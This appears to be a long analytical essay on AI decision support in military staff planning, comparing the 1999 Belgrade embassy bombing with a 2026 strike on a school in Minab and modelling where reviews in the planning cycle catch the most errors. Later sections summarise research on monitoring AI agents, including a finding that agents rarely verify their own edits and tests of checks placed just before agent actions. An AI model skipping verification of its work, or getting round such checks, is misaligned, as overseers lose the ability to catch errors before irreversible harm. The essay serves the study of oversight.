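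The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Soldiers who leave hard ethical decisions to software may become worse at making them, and may take less care if they can blame the software for a bad result.

A staff out of practice will struggle if an enemy cuts its network, or feeds the system decoys and false signals so that it produces confident plans from false data. The War on the Rocks article notes that Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision support partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses among officers. Officers with those weaknesses would be the least able to tell when the system was relying on false data.

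How quickly planning skills fade is unclear, because the evidence comes mainly from pilots and people in other professions. Planners may lose some skills that no longer matter, such as formatting annexes. It is harder to tell which clerical tasks also teach judgment. Writing a fuel table by hand is tedious, for example, but it teaches an officer how much fuel a battalion burns.

### What people get wrong without AI

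Imperfect reviewers of AI output can still be useful, because unaided planners also make many mistakes. In the third DASH experiment, people working under what Breaking Defense describes as deliberate pressure produced viable courses of action less than half the time. The West Point cadets misidentified 23 per cent of aircraft in practice rounds, even with clear pictures and no time limit.

Suppose an officer working alone would get 23 per cent of such judgments wrong, while a tool gets 10 per cent wrong. If the officer reviews the tool's answers, catches only half of its errors and wrongly changes 2 per cent of its correct answers, just under 7 per cent of the final answers are wrong. A mediocre reviewer with a good tool can therefore do much better than the same person alone, provided the tool is that accurate on the task at hand.

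AI can also help people who have too much to read. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 29 German soldiers 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria from 50 news articles. Soldiers with an AI tool for searching and summarising scored 18.2 on average, and those without it scored 11.5. Seven experts, whose work set the standard for correct answers, had no AI and no time limit and took an average of 3 hours 49 minutes.

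The gains came mainly on questions with short factual answers. On questions that required weighing ambiguous information, the difference was not statistically significant, although a modest benefit could easily go undetected in a group this small. Planners might therefore use AI to find the survey of the canal bridge and have an engineer judge whether the survey is reliable.

Much staff work, such as collecting data and assembling briefing slides, requires little judgment. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says AI could ideally take over technical detail and free people for larger questions, including whether an attack is lawful. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, argues on economic grounds that good data and human judgment become more valuable as machine prediction gets cheaper. The brigade at Fort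 Polk used its tools this way, using the time saved to build courses of action by hand.

A headquarters has to choose to use the time it saves for review. In the eight-hour example, the tool saves 4.3 hours. If the staff gives two of those to review, it doubles its checking time to four hours and still finishes 2.3 hours earlier than before. But if it also writes three drafts instead of one, it has only 80 minutes to check each, down from two hours.

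## How wrong targets passed review in Belgrade in 1999 and Minab in 2026

Extra time for review doesn't help if reviewers check a plan against the same wrong information that went into it. American forces have twice struck the wrong building after a series of checks with this weakness. On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens, according to TRT World. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

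In both cases, the weapons hit the building that planners had chosen. The staff who chose the embassy in Belgrade worked by hand with maps, and those who chose the school in Minab used the Maven Smart System.

### The embassy in Belgrade

The main public account of the first strike is the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), which the agency's director, George Tenet, delivered to a House committee that July. Tenet wanted to dispel suspicions that the bombing was deliberate, but most of the details he gave embarrass the CIA.

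In March 1999, US intelligence officers began considering bombing the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. The CIA assembled the target package itself, which it did not normally do. This was the only target the agency picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999).

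The officers had the headquarters' street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed coordinates to bomb it. In mid-April they consulted two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None showed the headquarters, so one officer estimated its position with intersection and resection, methods soldiers use to work out positions from known landmarks. These give only an approximate location, and Tenet said nobody should use them to aim bombs. The officer chose a building about 300 metres from the real headquarters, not realising that the building was the Chinese embassy.

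Staff then ran the coordinates through several databases to check for nearby embassies, hospitals or schools. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still had the old site, about four miles away. The 1997 map also put the embassy at the old site and showed an unidentified building at the target, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*. Satellite images showed no flags or seals on the building.

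American officials had visited the new Chinese embassy several times, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but nobody had entered it in the databases used in the review. CIA Director George Tenet explained that these databases existed to catalogue targets, so the people who maintained them paid little attention to places that nobody meant to attack. Checking several databases could not catch the error because all of them lacked the correct address.

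The target went through three review meetings at the CIA, where nobody explained or questioned how the officer had located the building. Nothing in the package indicated doubt about the location, so reviewers at the US European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed it was right. They checked the coordinates on the target sheet against those an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered in the database. Tenet called this process circular. It could catch a typing error but not a misplaced building, because both records would contain the same mistake. The collateral damage estimate used the same databases and showed no sensitive buildings in the area.

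Tenet argued that a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake. It probably would have, but only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. If the officer had picked a block of flats, an accurate list of embassies would not have protected the people in it. Asking how the officer had found the building would have exposed the weak method whatever the building was, and someone at any of the three meetings could have asked.

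Lack of time explains little of the error in Belgrade. About three weeks passed between the map work and the bombing, and CIA Director George Tenet refused to use time pressure as an excuse.

One intelligence officer suspected a mistake. He had heard about the target by chance and remembered information from a few years earlier that put the headquarters a block away. On Tuesday 4 May, he phoned the officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his view, but he did not manage to pass it on before he left for training on 6 and 7 May. He did not know that the building was already on the target list.

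He returned on Friday afternoon and learned that the bombing was planned for that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to on Tuesday, and another officer in Naples told him the aircraft was on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters. The people in Europe later said they thought he meant the building was still a legitimate target belonging to the same directorate. The strike followed shortly after the call.

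The officer was right about the location, though even he did not suspect that the target was an embassy. He first called three days before the strike, which was enough time to check an address. But the target stayed on the list while he looked for evidence, and nobody took the problem to the senior managers who could have stopped the strike. The CIA also had no written guidelines for officers who worked on targeting.

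### The school in Minab

Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. The most detailed account of the strike is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation from September. Its main sources are anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Pentagon has not released its report, so much of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed people.

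Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, gives the Minab prosecutor's April count of 156, which includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and a teacher's unborn child. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A July letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, and its figure for children is close to Bloomberg's. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) noted that the US government had not confirmed any toll, and quoted an Iranian-American journalist who said that all the figures came from the Iranian authorities.

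The school building had been visibly separate from the base for years. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound, but by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had an official website, and Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* cites archived copies of it. Images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the yard, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarizes a CNN report.

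In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a digital tool. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg report, says this tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

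### The MIDB and MARS databases

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s, and people often have to enter changes by hand. The Pentagon plans to replace it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work, but the changeover is years late and both systems are in use. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon's targeting manual, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

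MIDB holds both the target lists and the national no-strike lists, so one wrong entry can cause two checks to fail. As long as the record described the school as a naval facility, the school could become a target, and a search for protected places was unlikely to find it. The Belgrade databases had a similar weakness, since the staff who looked for embassies near the target relied on records that nobody had updated after the Chinese embassy moved.

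The Pentagon had long known about such problems. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs". In the mid-2010s, some MIDB data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old records of targets there, which took more than a year.

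### From the database to the strike list

Before the war with Iran, the analysts had much less time. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing CNN's reporting, says they started with mobile targets and sites that directly threatened US forces. They turned to fixed sites later and had not reached all of them when the strikes began. Much of the information behind the opening targets, including the data on the Minab compound, was more than ten years old.

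Starting with mobile targets is reasonable, because a missile launcher can move in an hour. But a building's use can also change while its coordinates remain correct. If 0.2 per cent of military buildings passed into civilian use each year, about 2 per cent of the records would be wrong after ten years without an update, and a list of 500 such buildings would contain about ten civilian ones. The real rate is not public, but even a very low rate could leave civilian buildings on a long list.

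Both databases carried warnings that old records needed checking before use, and a senior officer had to approve each target before it joined a strike list. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites CNN's earlier finding that senior commanders bypassed these warnings. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

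If this account is right, the warnings worked and the commanders overrode them. The number of targets that carried a warning is not public, and a warning that appears on most records is easy to ignore. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets had one. If an analyst needs four hours to vet a target fully, vetting all 600 would take 100 analysts three eight-hour days. A five-minute look at a recent image of each target might well have been enough to notice a playground, and would take 50 hours in total, which seven analysts could finish in one shift.

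The senators' letter points out that the administration spent weeks planning the war. Commanders also had a reason to hurry at the end, because the plan was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and delaying the whole attack might have spoiled that. But they could have dropped a single doubtful building from a list of 1,000 and checked it without delaying the rest, which would have weakened the attack very little.

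In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this in several minutes. Maven also identified the unit best placed to hit each target and suggested how to carry out the strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Staff entered the school's record, still labeled as naval, along with those of other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to The New York Times (2026).

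Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, but the officials could not explain why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. It has since added a function that looks for such faults. Before then, anyone who believed Maven was already checking the records would have taken the absence of an alert as reassurance, which would be an error of omission caused by automation bias.

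### The last reviews before the strike

Vetting was the check most suited to catching this error, because it can include new imagery, but the Pentagon's revised targeting manual still makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting for the first day of a war would be "unthinkable." The Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command vetted targets before the attack, but it is unclear whether they included this one.

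Former military leaders said in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people would normally have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They were describing usual practice and had no account of what reviewers did with the Minab site. If reviewers opened only the official record, they would have seen a naval facility, and lawyers using the same record would have judged the strike lawful. A second review could have helped if it included a recent image or a search for the site's name.

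Central Command's civilian-harm team, which staffing cuts had reduced from ten people to one, did not review the site either. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine in recent years and included mapping the civilians around a target. It's unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. The mapping could have revealed the school, unless the reviewer also started from MIDB.

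US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials in the Pentagon inquiry said the demand for such a large opening attack left less time to finalise targets. They described the strike as the result of many smaller decisions, with several missed chances to prevent it.

### Learning from the strike

The military normally assesses the result of a strike in three stages. Within a week, the first two had indicated that US forces hit the school. In the third, analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but as of early July the Pentagon had not requested this stage. Cohen also reports that Central Command restricted access to interviews with the people involved, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes.

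A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the strike clearly needed an independent investigation, which replaced the third stage, and that the findings took longer because the failures went back years. The need for independence justifies keeping Central Command from judging itself, but it is a weaker reason to withhold basic lessons from other staffs. If more records in MIDB had the same fault, people building the next day's target list needed to know within days.

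### Disputes about the cause

American leaders have not publicly accepted responsibility. In July, President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. But the preliminary military investigation found that the United States had hit the school by mistake, according to The New York Times. In September, UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

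Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an "active IRGC [Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps] cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). An active base next door would explain why planners wanted to attack the compound, but not why they aimed at a building that had been behind its own fence for ten years.

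People also disagree about the role of AI. The former officials who spoke to Semafor blame humans. They say the compound would have been a deliberate target, selected in advance from a list that Central Command has built over decades, whereas the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. This account explains well how the wrong label arose, but it is less helpful in explaining how the school was chosen from an old list for the first day's strikes.

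Bloomberg's sources named overreliance on Maven as one of several causes. Their inside knowledge of the Pentagon's inquiry makes their evidence on this point stronger, but they did not say which check people would have done if they had trusted Maven less. Palantir has an interest in denying fault, but two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts supported part of its case, saying the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise.

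The reports about warnings are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources say that commanders bypassed warnings in the databases, while Bloomberg's say that staff counted on Maven to provide warnings. Both may be right if the databases displayed warnings that people working in Maven did not see. In that case, showing those warnings in Maven might help the staff, but a commander could still override the warnings.

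The Pentagon's report could settle some of this. Investigators submitted it to Central Command in April, and officials said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had not named a cause by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian article that draws on reporting by The Atlantic.

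### What the comparison can show about AI

The Belgrade bombing shows that a wrong target can pass several reviews without any AI. Staff used a bad method to locate a building, and reviewers approved the result because nothing in their records contradicted it. Maven may still have made this old problem worse in the Minab case.

The school's label was wrong before anyone loaded it into Maven, so planners working by hand would have started with the same mistake. Hours of manual work might have given them more chances to look at a recent image. But the people who reviewed the Belgrade target had weeks and never asked how the officer had located it, so slower work alone might not have saved the school.

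Speed matters more when it raises the number of targets, and AI can increase harm by letting a force strike more of them. Tenet said that American and allied forces struck "many hundreds" of targets in 78 days in 1999. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged under 13 a day, while the first day of strikes on Iran had more than 1,000 targets. The comparison exaggerates the difference in workload, because planners could prepare the Iranian targets in advance. Still, suppose one target in 1,000 is a misidentified civilian building. A force that strikes 13 targets a day would hit one such building about every 11 weeks, and a force that strikes 1,000 a day would hit one daily. According to 72news.ru, the Pentagon counted 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war, and at that rate 13 of them would be misidentified civilian buildings.

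Neither case can show whether Maven raised or lowered the error rate. Both strikes are well known because they went wrong, and no public record shows how many wrong targets each process caught. Maven may have helped staff remove other schools from the list. To find out, the Pentagon could plant errors in old target records and compare how many are caught by two staffs, only one of them using Maven. It could also publish who opened a recent image of the school and what warnings they saw, which would show whether any of the saved hours were spent on checking.

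### The checks compared

In the table, "could have" means that the check would have exposed the error if staff had done it with accurate and independent information.

| Strike | Check | Could it have caught the error? | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | Finding the building on maps | Yes | No map showed the headquarters, and the officer used an approximate method |
| Belgrade | Three CIA meetings | Yes | Nobody asked how the officer had found the building |
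| Belgrade | Database review by European Command and the Joint Staff | Not as designed | It compared the coordinates with an entry that had the same error |
| Belgrade | Search for protected buildings and collateral damage estimate | Yes | The databases had the embassy at its old address |
| Belgrade | One officer's doubts | Yes | His message did not reach senior managers, and the target stayed on the list |
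| Minab | Reviews of the site from 2019 | Yes | The analyst's remark was in a separate tool, and later reviewers did not update MIDB |
| Minab | Updating records before the war | Yes | Analysts put mobile and high-threat targets first |
| Minab | Warnings about old records | Yes, if they had led to a new look at the site | Commanders reportedly bypassed them for "expediency" |
| Minab | Preparing the list in Maven | Unclear | Some staff expected alerts that Palantir says it was not responsible for providing |
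| Minab | No-strike list | Only if it included the school | MIDB, the source for the list, still recorded a naval facility |
| Minab | Target vetting | Yes, with recent imagery | It is unclear whether Central Command vetted this site |
| Minab | Civilian-harm review | Possibly | The team did not review the site |

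## Where in the planning cycle review is worth most

Asking the right question about the target in Belgrade, or checking a recent image of the one in Minab, could have stopped the strike, but no headquarters can check everything. A headquarters with 24 hours to plan has time for only a few thorough reviews, so it has to choose where in the planning cycle to do them.

The value of a check at step k is

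V = q·d·S − c

Here q is the chance that an error is present at the time of the check, and d is the chance that the check finds it. S is the loss avoided by finding it then, which is the full loss minus the loss from correcting the plan at that point. The last term, c, is the loss from the delay.

The earlier figures were 100 for a serious error and 5 for an hour's delay. If one planning step has a 5 per cent chance of adding an error, an hour-long check that catches 80 per cent of errors is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 − 5 = −1, so the staff should skip it. After two unchecked steps, the chance of an error, q, is 9.75 per cent, and the check is worth 2.8 if an hour is still enough to cover both steps. In general, a check is worth doing when q is greater than c/(d·S), where c is the figure for the delay, d is the share of errors the check catches and S is the figure for a serious error. Here that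 threshold is 6.25 per cent.

When a check can find several kinds of error, its benefit is the sum of q·d·S over those kinds, but c is subtracted only once. Its value also depends on the other checks. If an earlier check catches 90 per cent of wrong bridge capacities, q for that error falls to a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

Repeated checks can be very effective if they fail for unrelated reasons. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the odds that a piece of work is wrong after it has passed t such checks:

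odds = (ε/(1 − ε)) × (a/(1 − r))ᵗ

In this formula, ε is the original chance of an error, a is the chance that a check accepts wrong work, and r is the chance that it rejects correct work. With ε at 5 per cent, a at 20 per cent and r at 10 per cent, the chance of an error falls to 1.2 per cent after one check and 0.3 per cent after two. But if both checks use the same faulty database, the second accepts everything the first accepted, and the chance of an error stays at 1.2 per cent.

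### One final check or seven smaller ones

Suppose each of the seven steps of the military decision-making process (MDMP) has a 5 per cent chance of adding a serious error. Without any checks, 30 per cent of plans are faulty. If the staff checks its work after every step and catches 80 per cent of errors, each step leaves an error only 1 per cent of the time, and 6.8 per cent of finished plans are faulty (1 − 0.99⁷). If the staff instead checks only once, at the end, and catches 80 per cent of faulty plans, 6.0 per cent remain faulty (0.30 × 0.2).

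The final check looks slightly better only because the example assumes that reviewers who recognise a faulty plan correct every error in it. If they instead have the same 80 per cent chance of catching each error separately, the result is again 6.8 per cent. Compounding alone therefore does not justify reviewing early.

If polished writing and tidy briefing slides make errors harder to see and cut the final check's catch rate to 40 per cent, 18 per cent of plans remain faulty. The final check has to catch about 78 per cent of faulty plans to match the seven smaller checks.

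An experiment by Singh and Pawar seems to show that early checks are worth more than late ones. In a chain of AI agents writing a report, they ran a program that checks figures either after every agent or only at the end. Without the program, 60.7 per cent of the planted errors reached the final report. Checking only at the end lowered that to 58.4 per cent, while checking after every agent lowered it to 16.2 per cent. The check after the first agent accounted for a large part of the difference.

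However, the final check in this experiment could only detect errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. In the formula, S was close to zero. The result shows that a check does little good if nobody can act on it, which matters to a headquarters that finds a problem after the aircraft have taken off. It does not show how well a final check works when the commander can send the plan back.

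### Why early checks can be worth more

Errors are often easiest to see where they start, because later steps drop the details that would reveal them. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves a version of this for any multi-step process. If each step preserves at most a fraction η of the difference between good and bad earlier work, at most ηⁿ of that difference is left after n steps. A step that preserves only half loses about as much as six or seven steps that each preserve 90 per cent. Turning the canal bridge's capacity into a green line is such a step, so the engineers should check the number before it is turned into a line.

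When every step loses information at the same rate, evenly spaced checks work best, because they minimise the longest stretch of unchecked work. For a seven-step process with two checks before the end, Emadi's rule puts them after steps two and four. In the MDMP, those are mission analysis and the wargame, where the Army already has its main early checks. The rule is only a rough guide, because the theorem addresses a slightly different problem, which is how many finished products a factory has to test before it can tell which step caused the failures. A staff has only one plan, but an officer can go back to the original survey.

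Early checks also save rework. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* gives the expected time for a plan when a perfect check follows each of n steps and the staff redoes any step that fails: n(1 + v)/(1 − ε) times the length of one step, where v is the length of a check relative to a step and ε is the chance that a step contains an error. With seven two-hour steps, half-hour checks and an error rate of 5 per cent, the plan takes 18.4 hours on average. If the staff checks only the finished plan and starts again whenever it is faulty, the average is 20 hours, even if the final check takes no time.

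AI drafting changes this result. If a step takes 12 minutes and a check still takes half an hour, checking every step brings the total to 5.2 hours. Checking only at the end is now faster if the final check takes less than 2.2 hours, because starting again wastes little work. The officers at Fort Polk describe a similar experience in Modern War Institute. They write that manual staffs spend much of their energy keeping their products aligned after each change, and that AI tools took over that job.

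Two things limit this advantage. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, but a model that starts again from the same documents may repeat its mistake. And although software can redraft an order in minutes, the new draft doesn't undo movements already made, such as fuel trucks that left in response to the warning order.

The argument from rework often relies on the claim that a mistake in a software project can cost 100 times as much to fix late as at the start. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of this claim to a 1981 book by Barry Boehm and related work, which drew on projects from the 1970s. Another report listed nine sets of cost ratios as the results of studies, but only one set came from real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

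Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Fixing a problem in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than fixing it soon after it arose. However, most of the projects were small, and the data covered only problems fixed before delivery. At industry workshops, participants from IBM and Toshiba had reported that fixes after delivery on large projects took more than 100 times as much effort as early fixes, but they did not publish the data.

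All 171 teams also used a method with reviews built into each stage, and those reviews may have caught the mistakes that would have been expensive to fix later. In an older missile-defence project, late repairs cost not much more than early ones, and Boehm credited a deliberate effort to remove the main design risks early. Late repairs may therefore have cost little partly because the early checks were good.

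A headquarters therefore has no standard multiplier to put into S. The staff has to ask how many people have already acted on the error. Before the order goes out, correcting the reserve's route might mean changing three annexes. Two days later, it might mean moving a tank company and an ammunition dump at night.

The strongest reason for early review is that many courses of action (COAs) share the same premises. If an AI tool is about to generate 300 COAs from a route file that is wrong about a canal bridge, one phone call about the bridge can correct the file and keep the error out of all of them. Reviewers who wait for the finished COAs have to find the same error 300 times, and they can reject a COA for some other reason without learning about the bridge.

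### Lessons from factory inspection

Engineers have studied where to put inspections since at least the 1960s. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, considered how to choose both where to inspect on a production line and what share of items to inspect. They showed that the cheapest programme lies at an extreme point, which rules out most ways of spreading the effort. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966) found that, under certain conditions, the best plan at each stage is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it.

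In a simple model where each item takes the same effort to inspect and brings the same expected benefit, if one item is worth inspecting, they all are. This applies most directly to target lists, which contain hundreds of similar records. If the risk of relying on an old record justifies checking a recent image of one building, it also justifies checking every building with an equally old record. The model applies less well to a single order, where an officer finds the obvious errors in the first hour and fewer in the second.

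The rule is harder to apply when inspectors make mistakes. Eppen and Hurst (1974) found in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* that the best policy is usually to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another, but that this pattern does not always hold. In *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, Ballou and Pazer (1982) distinguished inspectors with a steady, known error rate from erratic ones. A staff officer at the end of a 20-hour shift is probably closer to the erratic kind, so a headquarters should be wary of relying on one late review by one person.

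A later survey by Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011), *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, shows how quickly the number of possible inspection arrangements grows. Each stage either has an inspection or does not, so a line with 21 stages has more than two million arrangements. The seven steps of the MDMP have only 128, which a laptop could compare in a moment. Finding realistic values for the inputs is harder for a staff. Most of the models in the survey assume a known defect rate for each stage, and many assume perfect inspectors. No army has published such rates for its planning steps.

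Factories without good data use rules of thumb. Tang and Tang (1996), in *When to Inspect!*, advise inspecting after steps that often produce defects. They also advise inspecting before costly steps, steps that a defect could jam, steps that would hide a defect, and assembly that is expensive to undo. In planning, the engineers' overlay hides a defect, and orders production is a form of assembly. But such rules can work for reasons other than those their supporters give. When Peters and Williams (1984), in *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*, tested five such rules, several performed well or badly regardless of the condition that was supposed to make them useful.

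### Checking each step or the final answer

AI researchers face a similar choice when they train language models to solve problems in several steps. They can reward the model for each correct step (process supervision) or only for a correct final answer (outcome supervision).

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps in school mathematics. Models trained either way got about the same share of final answers wrong. But among solutions with the right answer, 12.4 per cent of those from the best model trained directly on final answers contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 3.8 per cent for the best model trained on steps. These rates are uncertain because the people judging the solutions often disagreed. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and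 colleagues, 2023) found that step-by-step supervision clearly produced better checkers for a harder set of mathematics problems.

A plan can also look right for the wrong reasons. If errors in distance and speed cancel out, a reviewer who checks the tanks' arrival time will find nothing wrong, but the errors will matter as soon as the commander chooses a shorter route.

Later work has narrowed the case for checking each step. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared AI checkers across 14 fields, including law. Checkers that gave one verdict on a whole solution did at least as well as those that scored each step. The best checker overall wrote out its reasoning before giving a single verdict. Step-by-step checkers did well on short mathematics problems with reliable labels but got worse as solutions grew longer.

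False alarms add up when a checker reviews a solution step by step. If it wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good steps, a sound solution with seven steps passes 87 per cent of the time, but one with 50 steps passes only 36 per cent of the time. Step-by-step checkers also tend to reject a solution at its first mistake, even if a later step corrects it. In one set of mathematics problems, 15 per cent of solutions contained a wrong step but reached the right answer.

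The checkers that gave a single verdict used the intermediate steps as well as the answer. When Lee and colleagues replaced those steps with steps from other solutions, these checkers became much less accurate. They resemble an officer who reads the whole plan, including its assumptions, and so has much more to judge by than a commander who sees only a sketch map and a recommendation.

Judging final answers and checking the steps behind them also overlap. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training a model to judge final answers also makes it better at checking steps, since it has to find the bad step to reach the right verdict. Checking the steps directly can still improve results. In *PRIME* (2026), adding a check on the reasoning raised a small model's average score from 37.1 to 41.7 per cent and a larger model's from 43.2 to 47.1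 per cent, because rewards based only on the answer also went to lucky guesses.

Theorists disagree about how much this matters. According to Emadi's summary, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) conclude in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes is only modestly harder than learning from steps if the training data covers the relevant situations well enough. Emadi argues that this condition fails in long chains, where the coverage needed grows exponentially.

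All of this research depends on problems with known answers, which planners don't have. Nobody can look up the correct way to defend a bridge. A staff can check whether a route is passable or whether every task has a unit assigned to it, but it finds out whether the whole plan works only in battle. This favours checking each step that has a checkable answer, then reading the whole plan once. Software teams have begun to work this way. The system in *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) checks the specification, plan and task list before an AI agent writes any code, then tests the finished program.

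A headquarters that uses AI agents can't assume that the agents check their work as they go. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that the agents in its experiment followed only 6 to 14 per cent of their edits with a recognisable check.

### The case for late review

Reviewers early in the planning cycle can't catch changes that happen after their review. If 2 per cent of sites change use each year, about 18 per cent of ten-year-old records will be wrong (1 − 0.98¹⁰), even if every record was correct when written.

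This calculation provides a strong reason not to rely on old records, but little reason to delay reviewing them. At the same rate, the chance that a site changes use during three days of planning is about one in 6,000. A new image on the first day therefore removes almost all the risk and leaves time to choose another target.

Facts that change quickly, by contrast, can go out of date before the attack. The enemy battery in the earlier example has a 3 per cent chance of moving each hour. If the brigade attacks at hour 72, a sighting from the start of planning has an 11 per cent chance of still being right. A sighting from hour 24, when the order goes out, has a 23 per cent chance, and one from an hour before the attack has a 97 per cent chance. The number of people in a building can change as quickly, even if the building's use stays the same for decades.

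Late review is also the last chance to stop an irreversible act. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI agents, compares checks at three points. Checking a whole plan in advance lets people reject it before it does any harm, but they have to wait until the plan is complete. Checking each action just before it happens works even if the plan keeps changing, but people can't assess actions the agent hasn't yet proposed. Checking afterwards can help people learn from the harm but can't prevent it.

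The last check can be short. Althoubi (2026) tested a program that examines computer commands just before an AI agent runs them, described in *Look Before You Leap*. Across 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid ones but also stopped 10 per cent of the valid ones. If 50 commands in every 1,000 were invalid, it would stop 48 of those and 95 valid ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Its simplest tests caught half of all errors without any false alarms, which makes them better suited to the last check, when people have little patience for warnings.

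Althoubi also found a way to make late errors visible. When an AI agent specified a change to a file by line number, a shift of one line corrupted 99.1 per cent of the files without an error message. When the agent quoted the text to be replaced, a mismatch usually stopped the change. A strike order that gives only coordinates has the same weakness, since the weapon will hit whatever is there. If the order also describes the target as "a warehouse with two loading bays and no playground", the last person to see an image of it has a reason to stop the strike when the image doesn't match.

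### Six places to review a plan

The table assumes that each of three errors has a 10 per cent chance of occurring. Each cell shows an assumed chance of catching the error at that point, followed by the expected saving, q·d·S, if there were no other checks. Catching an error later saves less because more work has to be changed. The figures are illustrative and leave out the harm caused by delay, which each headquarters would need to subtract.

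| Review point | S | Wrong bridge capacity | Missing drone-defence task | Gap beside the next brigade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 100 | 90%: 9.0 | 0%: 0 | 0%: 0 |
| Mission analysis | 95 | 50%: 4.8 | 60%: 5.7 | 10%: 1.0 |
| Choice of COA | 90 | 40%: 3.6 | 30%: 2.7 | 20%: 1.8 |
| Orders production | 80 | 20%: 1.6 | 20%: 1.6 | 70%: 5.6 |
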